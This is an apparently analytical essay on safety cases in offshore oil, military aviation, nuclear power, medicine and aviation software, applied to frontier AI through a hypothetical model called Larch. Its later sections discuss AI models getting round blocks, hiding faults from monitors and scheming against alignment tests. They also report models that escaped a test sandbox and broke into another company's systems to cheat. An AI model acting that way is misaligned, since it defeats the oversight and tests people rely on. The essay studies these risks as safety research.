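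The developer could use the same calculation on Larch's safety case. If two outside reviewers return long lists with little overlap, many faults probably remain, and a third reviewer is worth paying for. A large overlap is more encouraging, but reviewers with the same training may miss the same faults. Greenwell's two reviewers had different training, and the one with more background in logic found a greater variety of fallacies in the aircraft separation case. All outside reviewers also depend on the developer for their evidence. If the security team never tried a subtle change, the reviewers can point out that it should have, but they cannot know whether the staff would have caught it.

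Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacies in a set of safety arguments, some using the list and some not. Researchers could test the other remedies similarly. They could plant known faults in a safety case, give it to ordinary reviewers, reviewers who have to write down defeaters, and teams with an appointed critic, and count the faults each group finds. This would be much cheaper than doing the safety work on a real system twice, and it would show which remedy best helps reviewers find faults in an argument. However, a group could find every planted fault and still miss a danger that was left out of the argument.

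## Industries that require a safety case

For decades, the law has required several British industries to write safety cases. Offshore oil and gas is the main example. Accidents in these industries test safety cases more harshly than deliberately planted faults do. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 shows how badly a safety case can fail.

### The offshore duty

On the night of 6 July 1988, staff on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, tried to restart a pump without knowing that somebody had removed a safety valve. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed that this caused a gas leak, which led to a series of explosions, according to the record of debates in the British Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The disaster killed 167 people.

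Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults, and courts had convicted the operator, Occidental, over some of them. Cullen thought that the inspections paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Its senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well. According to a government statement in Hansard (1990), he proposed that operators write a comprehensive safety case and that the regulator continuously review it. The energy department had overseen both production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Following one of Cullen's 106 recommendations, responsibility for safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

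Regulations made in 1992 turned the proposal into law, and HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes how they worked. The operator of a fixed platform, or the owner of a mobile rig, had to write a safety case for each installation. In it, the company had to show that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE then decided whether to accept the case. From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters without an accepted safety case, so HSE could keep a platform shut without proving that it was dangerous.

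HSE's staff raised their objections in "issue notes", ranked by severity. By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that a company had to resolve before HSE would accept its safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of notes, almost 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent hazard analysis and 15 per cent management. Companies responded by installing new equipment, looking for hazards more rigorously and improving the fire protection of escape routes. They had resolved most of the serious problems by the end of that month. HSE thought the prospect of scrutiny might have improved safety as much as the notes did, because companies looked for problems before HSE could find them.

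Under the 1992 regulations, once the regulator had accepted a safety case, the company had to keep it up to date and resubmit it every three years. Since 2005, companies have instead had to review it thoroughly at least every five years, and they need the regulator's acceptance for any major change.

Cullen believed that the people directly affected by a failure should organise safety, but efforts to involve them had mixed results. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, over a fifth thought that HSE wrote the safety cases. Among the workers' safety representatives, 19 per cent seemed unaware that managers had to consult them about the case. Companies struggled to make a complex document useful to people on the drilling floor.

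### Did it save lives?

HSE estimated the effect on risk from 13 safety cases that contained enough numerical data, comparing the risk before and after the improvements each company had planned. The expected number of deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 to 1.19 a year, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. These figures are estimates of risk based on the companies' own safety cases and partly on unfinished work, so they don't show that accidents had fallen. Companies seeking acceptance of their safety cases also had a reason to report large improvements.

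Even if the risk fell by that much, the regulations may not have been the main cause. Researchers at Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine of the companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other twelve said the main influence was Cullen's report. Many companies had altered their platforms soon after the disaster, on their own initiative or to comply with separate rules on emergency valves. Some had probably acted because they expected the 1992 regulations. The researchers estimated that the industry spent £2.3–2.6 billion in response to Piper Alpha by the end of 1995, and attributed only a little over half of that to the safety case regulations.

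The effect of the offshore safety case regulations is hard to measure because they applied to every installation in British waters, which left no comparison group. Disasters are also too rare for their number to show much. Suppose that, without the regulations, a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha would happen at random about once every 20 years. The chance of none in the next 20 years would be e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. If the regulations halved the rate, the chance would rise to e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61 per cent. Twenty years without such a disaster would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely if the regulations halved the risk as if they did nothing.

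Total deaths are not a much better measure. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an academic critique, found that North Sea safety was normally of a high standard but that major disasters had pushed up the fatality figures. Any improvement in the figures after a new law may therefore depend mostly on whether a disaster happens in the following years. The critique called the regulations a major step in the right direction but found gaps in them.

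The HSE evaluation is reasonable evidence that writing and assessing safety cases led companies to find and fix hazards. We cannot tell from it how many deaths the regulations prevented, or whether companies could have saved more lives by spending the £1.2 billion or more differently. In the survey, 72 per cent of workers felt more confident that somebody was managing the risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case, though that confidence is useful only if the safety case is right.

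### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the RAF had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air over Helmand in Afghanistan, and within 90 seconds the crew received a fire warning. They turned towards Kandahar airfield. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier crew saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

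Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and met a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines. Each part may have been working as its designers intended, but the combination was dangerous. Engineers had installed the original pipe in about 1969, added to it in about 1979, and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

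The aircraft had a safety case, which should have caught this. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

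According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the listed hazards "open", meaning that nobody had dealt with them, and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team later classified H73 as "tolerable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

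The safety case also described an aircraft that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the errors, including these:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fire protected the area where the fire began | The area had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout flight, for extra air conditioning |
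| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings were already leaking about 30 times a year in 1988 |

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected the second row, and probably the other three. But Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had any part in the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

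According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved undermined the whole process by assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. Someone who already believes an aircraft is safe will see an open hazard as an unfinished form and has little reason to inspect the pipe. This is the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about, though here it began before anyone started writing the argument.

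Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each year counts as one trial, the rule for clean test records given earlier shows that 30 years without a fire of this kind is consistent with a yearly chance of up to 10 per cent. Only about 16 of those years came after the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, and counting only those years raises the limit to about 19 per cent. There had also been warnings. Fuel had escaped during refuelling before and re-entered the fuselage further back, and in November 2004 a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod.

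Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. He is probably right that careful engineers would have found the fire risk, since finding it needed no new science. It is less certain that the ministry would have acted in time. The actual safety case may even have done harm, because readers who believed the area had a fire suppression system had less reason to worry about fires there.

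Someone with no knowledge of aircraft could have seen that 40 per cent of the hazards were still open, so the structure of the safety case was not the main problem. A list of hazards makes such gaps easy to find, but it only helps if someone reads it and is willing to withhold a signature.

### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted 80 of them, as Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, noted with approval. He did not want to abolish safety cases. In his 2017 speech he called them invaluable when people use them properly, but "open to abuse and lassitude". His remedies mostly concern who does the work and how much paper it produces:

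- The armed forces and their regulator should write the safety cases themselves instead of paying the manufacturer to do it.
- The people who fly and maintain the aircraft should have a major role in writing them and keeping them up to date.
- Each type of aircraft should have one concise case for its whole life, supported by a single register of risks.
- The documents should be short, accessible, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk.
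- The name should change to "risk case", to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

The last remedy drew on advice from two safety engineers at York, John McDermid and Tim Kelly. They thought that the author of a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should point out where more work is necessary. Haddon-Cave was also wary of argument diagrams, some of which he had seen stretch to several yards. He warned that a diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when its top box states that the aircraft is safe.

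The government set up an independent regulator for military aviation, the Military Aviation Authority. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered the new name, "risk case", but rejected it, and the authority still defines a safety case as an argument that a system "is safe". The authority has found that safety cases too often contain evidence without a coherent argument connecting it to the claim. Safety cases were therefore still being produced as unread paperwork after the review, although the authority's audits at least expose the problem.

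Some of the remedies were not new either. Cullen had heard much the same complaints when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. A railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The ministry was outsourcing the Nimrod work in the same years, so a public inquiry in one industry doesn't seem to reliably change how another works.

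### Nuclear plants and driverless cars

Nuclear operators have had to produce safety cases for longest. A British licensing law of 1965 requires the company that holds the site licence to write them for every phase of a plant's life. The company reviews the whole case periodically, usually every ten years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can withhold permission for important steps, such as restarting a reactor after a major inspection. An ONR guide lets companies cite documents they hold for other laws instead of repeating them in the safety case.

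Inspection results can force an operator to revise its safety case. In 2018, engineers at Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, found more cracks than expected in the graphite core of one reactor. The reactor stayed shut for over two years while its operator, EDF, made a new safety case. In August 2020 the regulator let it run again, but only for about six months. Because EDF had predicted how the cracks would develop, engineers could tell from the inspection that the prediction was wrong while the reactor could still be shut down safely.

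Automated driving is the closest of these industries to AI, because the software that recognises pedestrians learns from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Under UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, the developer of a driverless vehicle writes a safety case and has independent assessors check it. The standard does not specify how safe the vehicle must be. It lists many dangers and design problems for the developer to consider, which may help people notice omissions.

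UL 4600 also ties claims in the safety case to measurements on the road. For example, a developer might claim that its cars will encounter an object they cannot identify at most once every 1,000 miles. If this happens once every 200 miles in the first month, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt. Nimrod's engineers could have checked their estimate of fuel leaks the same way.

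A developer can ignore UL 4600 without breaking the law. In October 2023, California used its own permit rules to suspend the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her while pulling over. Another vehicle had thrown her into the car's path. Unless a regulator has to accept the safety case, a developer can write one, find it unconvincing and still put its cars on the road.

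### What the safety cases could draw on

Engineers in the older industries understood the physics of the accidents they were trying to prevent. Fuel burns when it touches a hot enough pipe, and gas explodes when it leaks and meets a spark. A reviewer can dispute how likely a leak is, but not what a fire would do. By contrast, even the cause of a mistake can be hard to find when a learned pedestrian detector makes it.

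These industries also had records of failures, such as decades of leaks and burst pipes. These records made numerical estimates possible, though not always believable. Some offshore managers questioned how much weight to put on calculations of expected deaths, and many companies had to hire contractors to do this work.

Designs in these industries stayed the same long enough to study. One drilling company complained to the Aberdeen researchers about having to write separate safety cases for identical rigs. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would rarely have to write separate safety cases for identical systems.

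The skill of the people who read the case also matters. HSE's staff knew enough to question the engineering as well as the paperwork. Kelly warned in an article on the traps of safety cases, summarised in the Military Aviation Authority's manual, that organisations recognise the need for people who can write a safety case but often overlook the need for people who can criticise one.

Skilled reviewers also need the power to reject a safety case and enough independence to use that power. HSE could close platforms, and it neither owned nor needed them. The Ministry of Defence owned the Nimrods, commissioned their safety case and approved it, while its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years. Rejecting the safety case would have meant admitting that it could not yet show its own aircraft were safe to fly, when it needed them in Afghanistan and Iraq.

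## Industries that decide by other means

US regulators approve medicines, airliner software and changes to nuclear plants without asking for a British-style safety case. They settle part of each decision before anyone has seen the evidence and leave the rest to judgement, rather than relying on a panel's unaided impression. The international body that classifies causes of cancer does the same.

### Drug approval

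The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug only if its maker has shown that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Proof that it works normally comes from controlled trials. Before a trial starts, the company writes down the main outcome (such as deaths within a year), the number of patients and the statistical test.

Choosing the outcome in advance matters because a useless drug otherwise gets many chances to look good. Suppose a company measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if only one outcome counts.

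FDA reviewers weigh a new drug's benefits against its risks without using a formula. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes a table with rows for the patient's condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. In each row, reviewers enter the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in another. They then make an overall judgement about the drug. A drug that damages the liver of one patient in 500 might be acceptable for a cancer with no other treatment, but not for preventing headaches in otherwise healthy people.

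For a rare and serious disease, the FDA may accept smaller trials and more uncertainty. The drug must still meet the legal standard of "substantial evidence" that it works, and sympathy for the patients can't replace that evidence.

Trials also miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the rule for clean test records puts the rate below about 1 in 1,000. That could still mean up to about 1,000 cases among a million users. The agency can therefore require further studies after approval, or restrict how doctors use the drug.

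### Cancer classification

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes experts for about eight days to decide whether something can cause cancer. Under the rules in IARC's *Preamble* (2019), separate subgroups grade the evidence from human studies, from animal experiments, and on mechanisms, meaning how the substance might cause cancer. The full group reviews the grades and combines them according to a published table. These are some of the combinations:

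| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanism | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | Carcinogenic (Group 1) |
| Limited | Sufficient | Limited | Probably carcinogenic (2A) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells | Probably carcinogenic (2A) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Limited | Possibly carcinogenic (2B) |
| Inadequate | Limited | Limited | Not classifiable (3) |

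The experts use most of their judgement in assigning the grades. For example, human evidence is "sufficient" only if they can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence", and competent people may disagree about whether they can. Confounding occurs when something else, such as smoking, explains why the exposed people got cancer. To limit the influence of personal interests, the rules bar experts with conflicts of interest from the evaluation and require someone unconnected with a study to lead the discussion of it.

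The classification covers only whether something can cause cancer, not how likely it is to do so at ordinary levels of exposure. "Not classifiable" also does not mean safe. The experts need several high-quality studies that agree and cover the full range of human exposure before they can conclude that the human evidence suggests no cancer risk. Even then, IARC accepts that nobody can exclude a very small risk. By a similar standard, five tests that found nothing wrong with Larch might only justify calling it "not classifiable".

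An advisory group recommended describing the methods in more detail so that outsiders could follow them (IARC, 2019). Publishing the rules also lets critics challenge specific ones. The American Chemistry Council, whose members make some of the chemicals under review, objects that certain laboratory results can count as evidence of mechanism and so raise a chemical's classification. The council has a commercial interest, but other scientists can judge its objection without reopening the whole evaluation.

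### Airliner software

Airliner software has to meet very demanding safety targets, and nobody can test it for long enough to show that it meets them. DO-178C, the current industry standard, specifies what developers have to do instead. Holloway reports in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that following the previous version was the main route to regulatory approval for about two decades.

Engineers first assign the software a level according to the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level A is the most critical, and Level E carries no requirements. Higher levels have more objectives and require more of the checking to be independent of the developers.

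Level A requires more thorough testing than Level B. Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has asked for it, but a programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". Level B requires tests in which the whole condition comes out true and false. Two tests are enough, one with both parts true and one with both false, and the faulty program passes both. Level A also requires tests showing that each part can change the result by itself. The faulty program fails when the wheels are on the ground but the pilot has not asked for reverse thrust.

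The standard doesn't explain why all these activities should make software safe enough. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the implicit argument as an assurance case, a broader term that covers safety cases. They found it hard to identify the warrants, the reasons the evidence should support the claims. The argument also depends on a separate safety process and on correct requirements for the aircraft as a whole. If the requirements are wrong, software can satisfy every objective and still be dangerous. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, software repeatedly pushed the nose down, as designed, in response to faulty sensor readings.

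Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, accept that aviation software has a good safety record, but say that little is known about whether the standards governing it work. Careful companies might have written good software without them. A report from the research institute SRI suggests that assurance cases could adapt to new techniques more quickly than standards. Larch's developer would need that flexibility, because nobody has decades of experience showing which activities make a model safe.

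### Changes to nuclear plants

Suppose the operator of an American nuclear plant wants to test certain valves less often. If the change needs approval, the operator can follow Regulatory Guide 1.174 from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The current version, NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets five conditions. The change must:

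- comply with the regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption;
- preserve defence in depth, the successive layers that prevent accidents and limit their effects;
- leave sufficient safety margins;
- increase risk only slightly, if at all;
- come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

For the fourth condition, the operator estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged. An increase of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. The commission considers an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year only if the plant's total is below one in 10,000 per year, and it normally won't consider a larger increase. A fleet of 100 reactors, each with a total of one in 10,000 per year, would have one damaged core per century on average. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter.

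These figures are only "indicative". The commission writes, "None of the individual analyses is sufficient in and of itself." Its staff consider the risk estimate together with the margins and the layers of protection. The operator doesn't have to combine the evidence formally, but it must document each piece and justify its methods.

One reason to require layers of protection as well as numerical risk estimates is that a risk model leaves out failures nobody has thought of. As Ord and colleagues pointed out, an estimate of one in a million is only as good as the argument behind it. A strong containment building protects the public even if the engineers have misunderstood how the reactor core might be damaged.

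Numerical risk estimates are becoming more important in nuclear regulation. NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026) endorses an industry method for evaluating changes at plants that use newer licensing methods. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) discusses a plan to add numerical limits to the rule on changes that operators make without prior approval. The increase in core damage frequency would have to be below one in two million per year. Operators would still have to maintain margins and defence in depth, but the committee warned that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally introduce new weaknesses.

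### The decision to launch Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Its booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. A presidential commission found that hot gas had leaked through one joint. At ignition the joint opened slightly, and the ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer, so it moves more slowly.

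Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had worried about this. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F (12°C), had done the most damage to the seals, and the forecast for Challenger was 31°F (−1°C). An extract from a statistical article, reprinted by the University of Waterloo, describes the three-hour teleconference they joined with NASA the night before the launch. Thiokol first recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F. NASA managers objected, partly because gas had also got past a seal at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

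A graph of the earlier damage played an important part in the discussion. It showed the seven flights on which heat had damaged the seals in these joints. Their temperatures ranged from 53 to 75°F with no clear trend, so people concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. The graph left out the 16 flights without damage, because people thought those flights contained no information about temperature. Putting them back changes the picture:

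| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 0 |
| 65°F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is:

(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) = 1/253

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the data. But anyone on the call could have done the calculation by hand.

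Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989, using only data from before the accident. They fitted a curve relating the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, t, to the chance p that heat would damage a given primary O-ring, the first of the two in each joint:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t

At 31°F this gives p ≈ 0.82, so about five of the six primary rings would be damaged. At 60°F fewer than one would be, on average. A damaged ring can still hold, so they estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure separately. It was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and at least 2 per cent at 60°F. Allowing for uncertainty in the 31°F estimate gave an average of at least 16 per cent.

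Waiting for warmer weather would therefore have greatly reduced the risk, but the shuttle would still have been unsafe. At 2 per cent per launch, the chance of at least one disaster in 25 launches is about 40 per cent.

The estimate for 31°F is also uncertain because it extends the curve 22 degrees below the coldest launch on record. The burden of proof determined whether that uncertainty favoured launching or waiting. In a normal review, the contractor had to show that the boosters were ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, told the commission that the engineers had to prove that night that the launch was unsafe.

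They couldn't have done so even with the 1989 analysis, which estimated a 13 per cent chance of catastrophe. That risk is far too high to show that a launch is safe, but it leaves an 87 per cent chance that the seals will hold, so the same evidence would have stopped the launch under the normal rule and allowed it under the reversed one.

### Would a written argument have stopped it?

If Thiokol had been required to defend a written claim that the joints would seal at 31°F, the gap in its evidence would have been plain, because it had no launches below 53°F to cite. It would also have had to justify ignoring temperature, and a reader who saw the seven damaged flights might have asked about the other 16. The officials who gave the final approval didn't know that the engineers had objected, but they might have learned this from a document that listed the objections.

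After the private discussion, however, Thiokol did send NASA a signed page of reasons for launching. In it, the company acknowledged that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat, but called the temperature data inconclusive and relied on the secondary ring as a backup. The launch therefore went ahead even though the main defeater had been written down.

NASA also kept a list of critical parts, with a written justification for accepting each one. In 1982 it changed the entry for this joint because engineers no longer trusted the secondary ring as a backup. Thiokol's argument therefore relied on a premise that NASA's records contradicted. An independent reader with a few days might have noticed this, but the argument was reviewed in one night by people who wanted to launch.

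A written safety argument would probably not have stopped the Challenger launch unless Thiokol had also had to prove that the joints would seal, and someone independent had been able to veto the launch. The Nimrod safety case went wrong in much the same way. For Challenger, a clear temperature limit that stated what to measure might have done more good. The boosters did have a specification of 40 to 90°F, but NASA managers argued that it referred to the temperature of the fuel inside.

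Even after the Challenger accident, it wasn't settled how to assess risk better. Boisjoly complained in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that neither organisation had adequately rethought its approach to risk. In 1988 a National Academies committee reviewed NASA's new method for ranking critical failures and found "many excellent ideas" in it, but suggested simplifying it. The committee used the O-rings to illustrate trend analysis and risk assessment.

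### Making combined evidence trustworthy

Criteria set in advance protect against a panel's bias toward the answer it wants. Before testing Larch, the developer could write down which results would stop the 500 engineers from using it, and who would have to prove what if the results were unclear. The criteria can't cover everything, so the panel should still be able to reject Larch if it passes every test but something unexpected turns up. Letting the panel approve Larch after a failed test is more dangerous, so the panel should then have to explain in writing why the criterion was wrong.

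In separate assessment, different people grade each line of evidence before anyone combines the results. Otherwise, a panel that has just heard that outside testers found nothing may grade the alignment assessment too generously. Separate graders don't help when a common cause skews several lines of evidence, such as Larch recognising that the tests are tests.

IARC's table partly addresses this problem. Animal experiments and tests on animal cells can mislead if a substance affects animals differently from people. A substance therefore generally needs support from at least one line of evidence involving people or human cells to be classed as "probably carcinogenic". Larch's developer could adopt a similar rule and refuse to approve the model, even if its test results are favourable, without at least one favourable line of evidence from real work.

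Dissent is useful only if it reaches whoever makes the decision, and IARC is weak on this point. Its experts aim for broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement, and IARC doesn't release their working drafts because these could misrepresent the consensus. This protects frank discussion, but outsiders can't tell a narrow majority from a unanimous group. Larch's panel could record each member's own risk estimate before the discussion and send the estimates to the board with any written objections. If eight members estimate the risk at 1 in 10,000 and a ninth estimates it at 1 in 20, the board should hear from the ninth before it approves anything.

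Outcomes show whether earlier judgements were sound, but people have to decide in advance what would count as evidence of a problem. NASA's shuttles kept returning with damaged O-rings, and managers took the safe returns as a sign that the joints could tolerate some damage. They could have treated each damaged ring as a design failure, since engineers had never intended hot gas to reach the rings.

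Catastrophes are too rare to provide this feedback, so regulators watch for smaller failures. In the valve example, the NRC would want the operator to detect worsening performance long before it endangered the public. Larch's developer could count the times Larch tries to get round a block, including attempts the monitors stop, and set a monthly number at which the engineers have to stop using Larch.

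## When a structured case can be made for an advanced AI system

A strong safety case needs a precise claim, a credible list of hazards, measurements that predict real behaviour, a system that stays as assessed, and evidence that holds even if the model or its users work against the test. For example, a monthly count of Larch's attempts to get round blocks is useful only if Larch isn't hiding them. Engineers in older industries rarely had to worry about this, because valves and oil platforms don't deliberately hide faults. They could also take several of the other conditions for granted, which an AI developer can't.

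### Five conditions

AI developers can write precise claims. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also counts if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. This definition is far clearer than "dangerous at hacking", though testers might disagree about what "many" means.

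A safety claim also has to name a setting, and customers use general-purpose models in thousands of settings that the developer never sees. A hospital that used Larch to maintain its records system could make a precise safety claim about that system, but would need a safety case for Larch itself to support it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers do not currently provide such component safety cases.

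Listing the hazards credibly is harder. The insulin pump had only three hazards to list. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. A hazard list from the month before might have included escaping and cheating, but probably not attacking another company in order to cheat. Experts can list the necessary steps with some confidence when the claim is narrow, such as that novices won't get help with one type of weapon. When an agent has wide access, the reliability of the list depends on how thoroughly people searched for hazards.

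Measurements should predict what happens outside the test. The forecasts of cracks at Hunterston did so until an inspection proved them wrong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two predictions that safety cases often rely on. One is that a model that doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that testers will see milder forms of a dangerous capability before the dangerous form appears. A developer could check both by writing down its forecasts and comparing them with what users later achieve.

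Some developers have not explained how they get from a score to a forecast. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, but did not explain why it thought they couldn't already do so, or what result would have changed its mind. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi argue more generally, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, that current tests readily show what a model can do but rarely give rigorous evidence of what it can't.

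AI systems also change soon after they are assessed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked many questions about biology. Two months later, it had cut these blocks by about 85 per cent because they stopped too many harmless requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). According to the change log in the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI added results from updated alignment tests nineteen days after the launch, and a description of new always-on agents built on the model a week later. Each such change would require a revised safety case. A company that runs a model on its own computers can at least control the changes, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can retrain it.

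The last condition, evidence that survives opposition, most separates AI from the older industries. Buck Shlegeris, head of the research group Redwood Research, argues that safety engineering may be the wrong field to copy for this reason. Engineers of aircraft and reactors mostly struggle with the complexity of a huge number of parts, each of which they can understand and test. An AI agent is a fairly simple arrangement around a component that nobody understands well, and the danger is that this component or its users will act as an adversary. If one prompt in a million got past a filter, ordinary users would hardly ever come across it, but an attacker who found it could use it every time.

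Shlegeris knew of attempts to adapt safety cases to adversaries but considered them experimental. Testing can partly address his objection, because a developer can pay skilled people to attack the filter. But the developer can't easily obtain a scheming model as capable as the one under test to attack the alignment assessment. Evidence about human attackers is therefore likely to be better than evidence about hostile models.

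### Four families of argument

In *How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four categories, which they illustrated by asking how somebody might show that a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Family | Why the AI system is safe | Why the diamond is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | The robber is an infant who can't walk |
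| Control | It couldn't cause one under the developer's restrictions | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but wouldn't | The robber is committed to obeying the law |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser vouches for it | The manager of a security firm vouches for the diamond |

They expected developers to move down the table as models became more capable. They also rated 16 specific arguments on how soon a developer could use each one, how much confidence it could give, and how powerful a system it could cover. No argument got full marks on all three.

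When inability arguments fail, the natural next step is a control argument, which relies on containing and monitoring the model. A control argument is only as strong as the testers' ability to anticipate what a capable model would try. Safeguards against misuse rest on the same kind of argument, with human users as the adversary.

### What is left of inability arguments

An inability argument is the simplest of the four because it depends only on what the model fails to do. The developer doesn't have to show that the model has good aims, that users are honest or that any safeguard works. The argument would still hold if the model were stolen. If the model is weak enough, the argument can also hold despite some error in the tests. For example, nobody needed a precise test to see that OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 would not cause a catastrophe.

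In March 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues thought that existing models seemed "utterly incapable" of causing catastrophic outcomes. They expected this inability argument to stop working as models improved, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported Shlegeris's forecast that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

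By late 2026 they had failed for two major harms, at least for the strongest models:

| Harm | What developers have reported | Is there still an inability argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, having rated earlier models High | No |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as having relevant capabilities | No |
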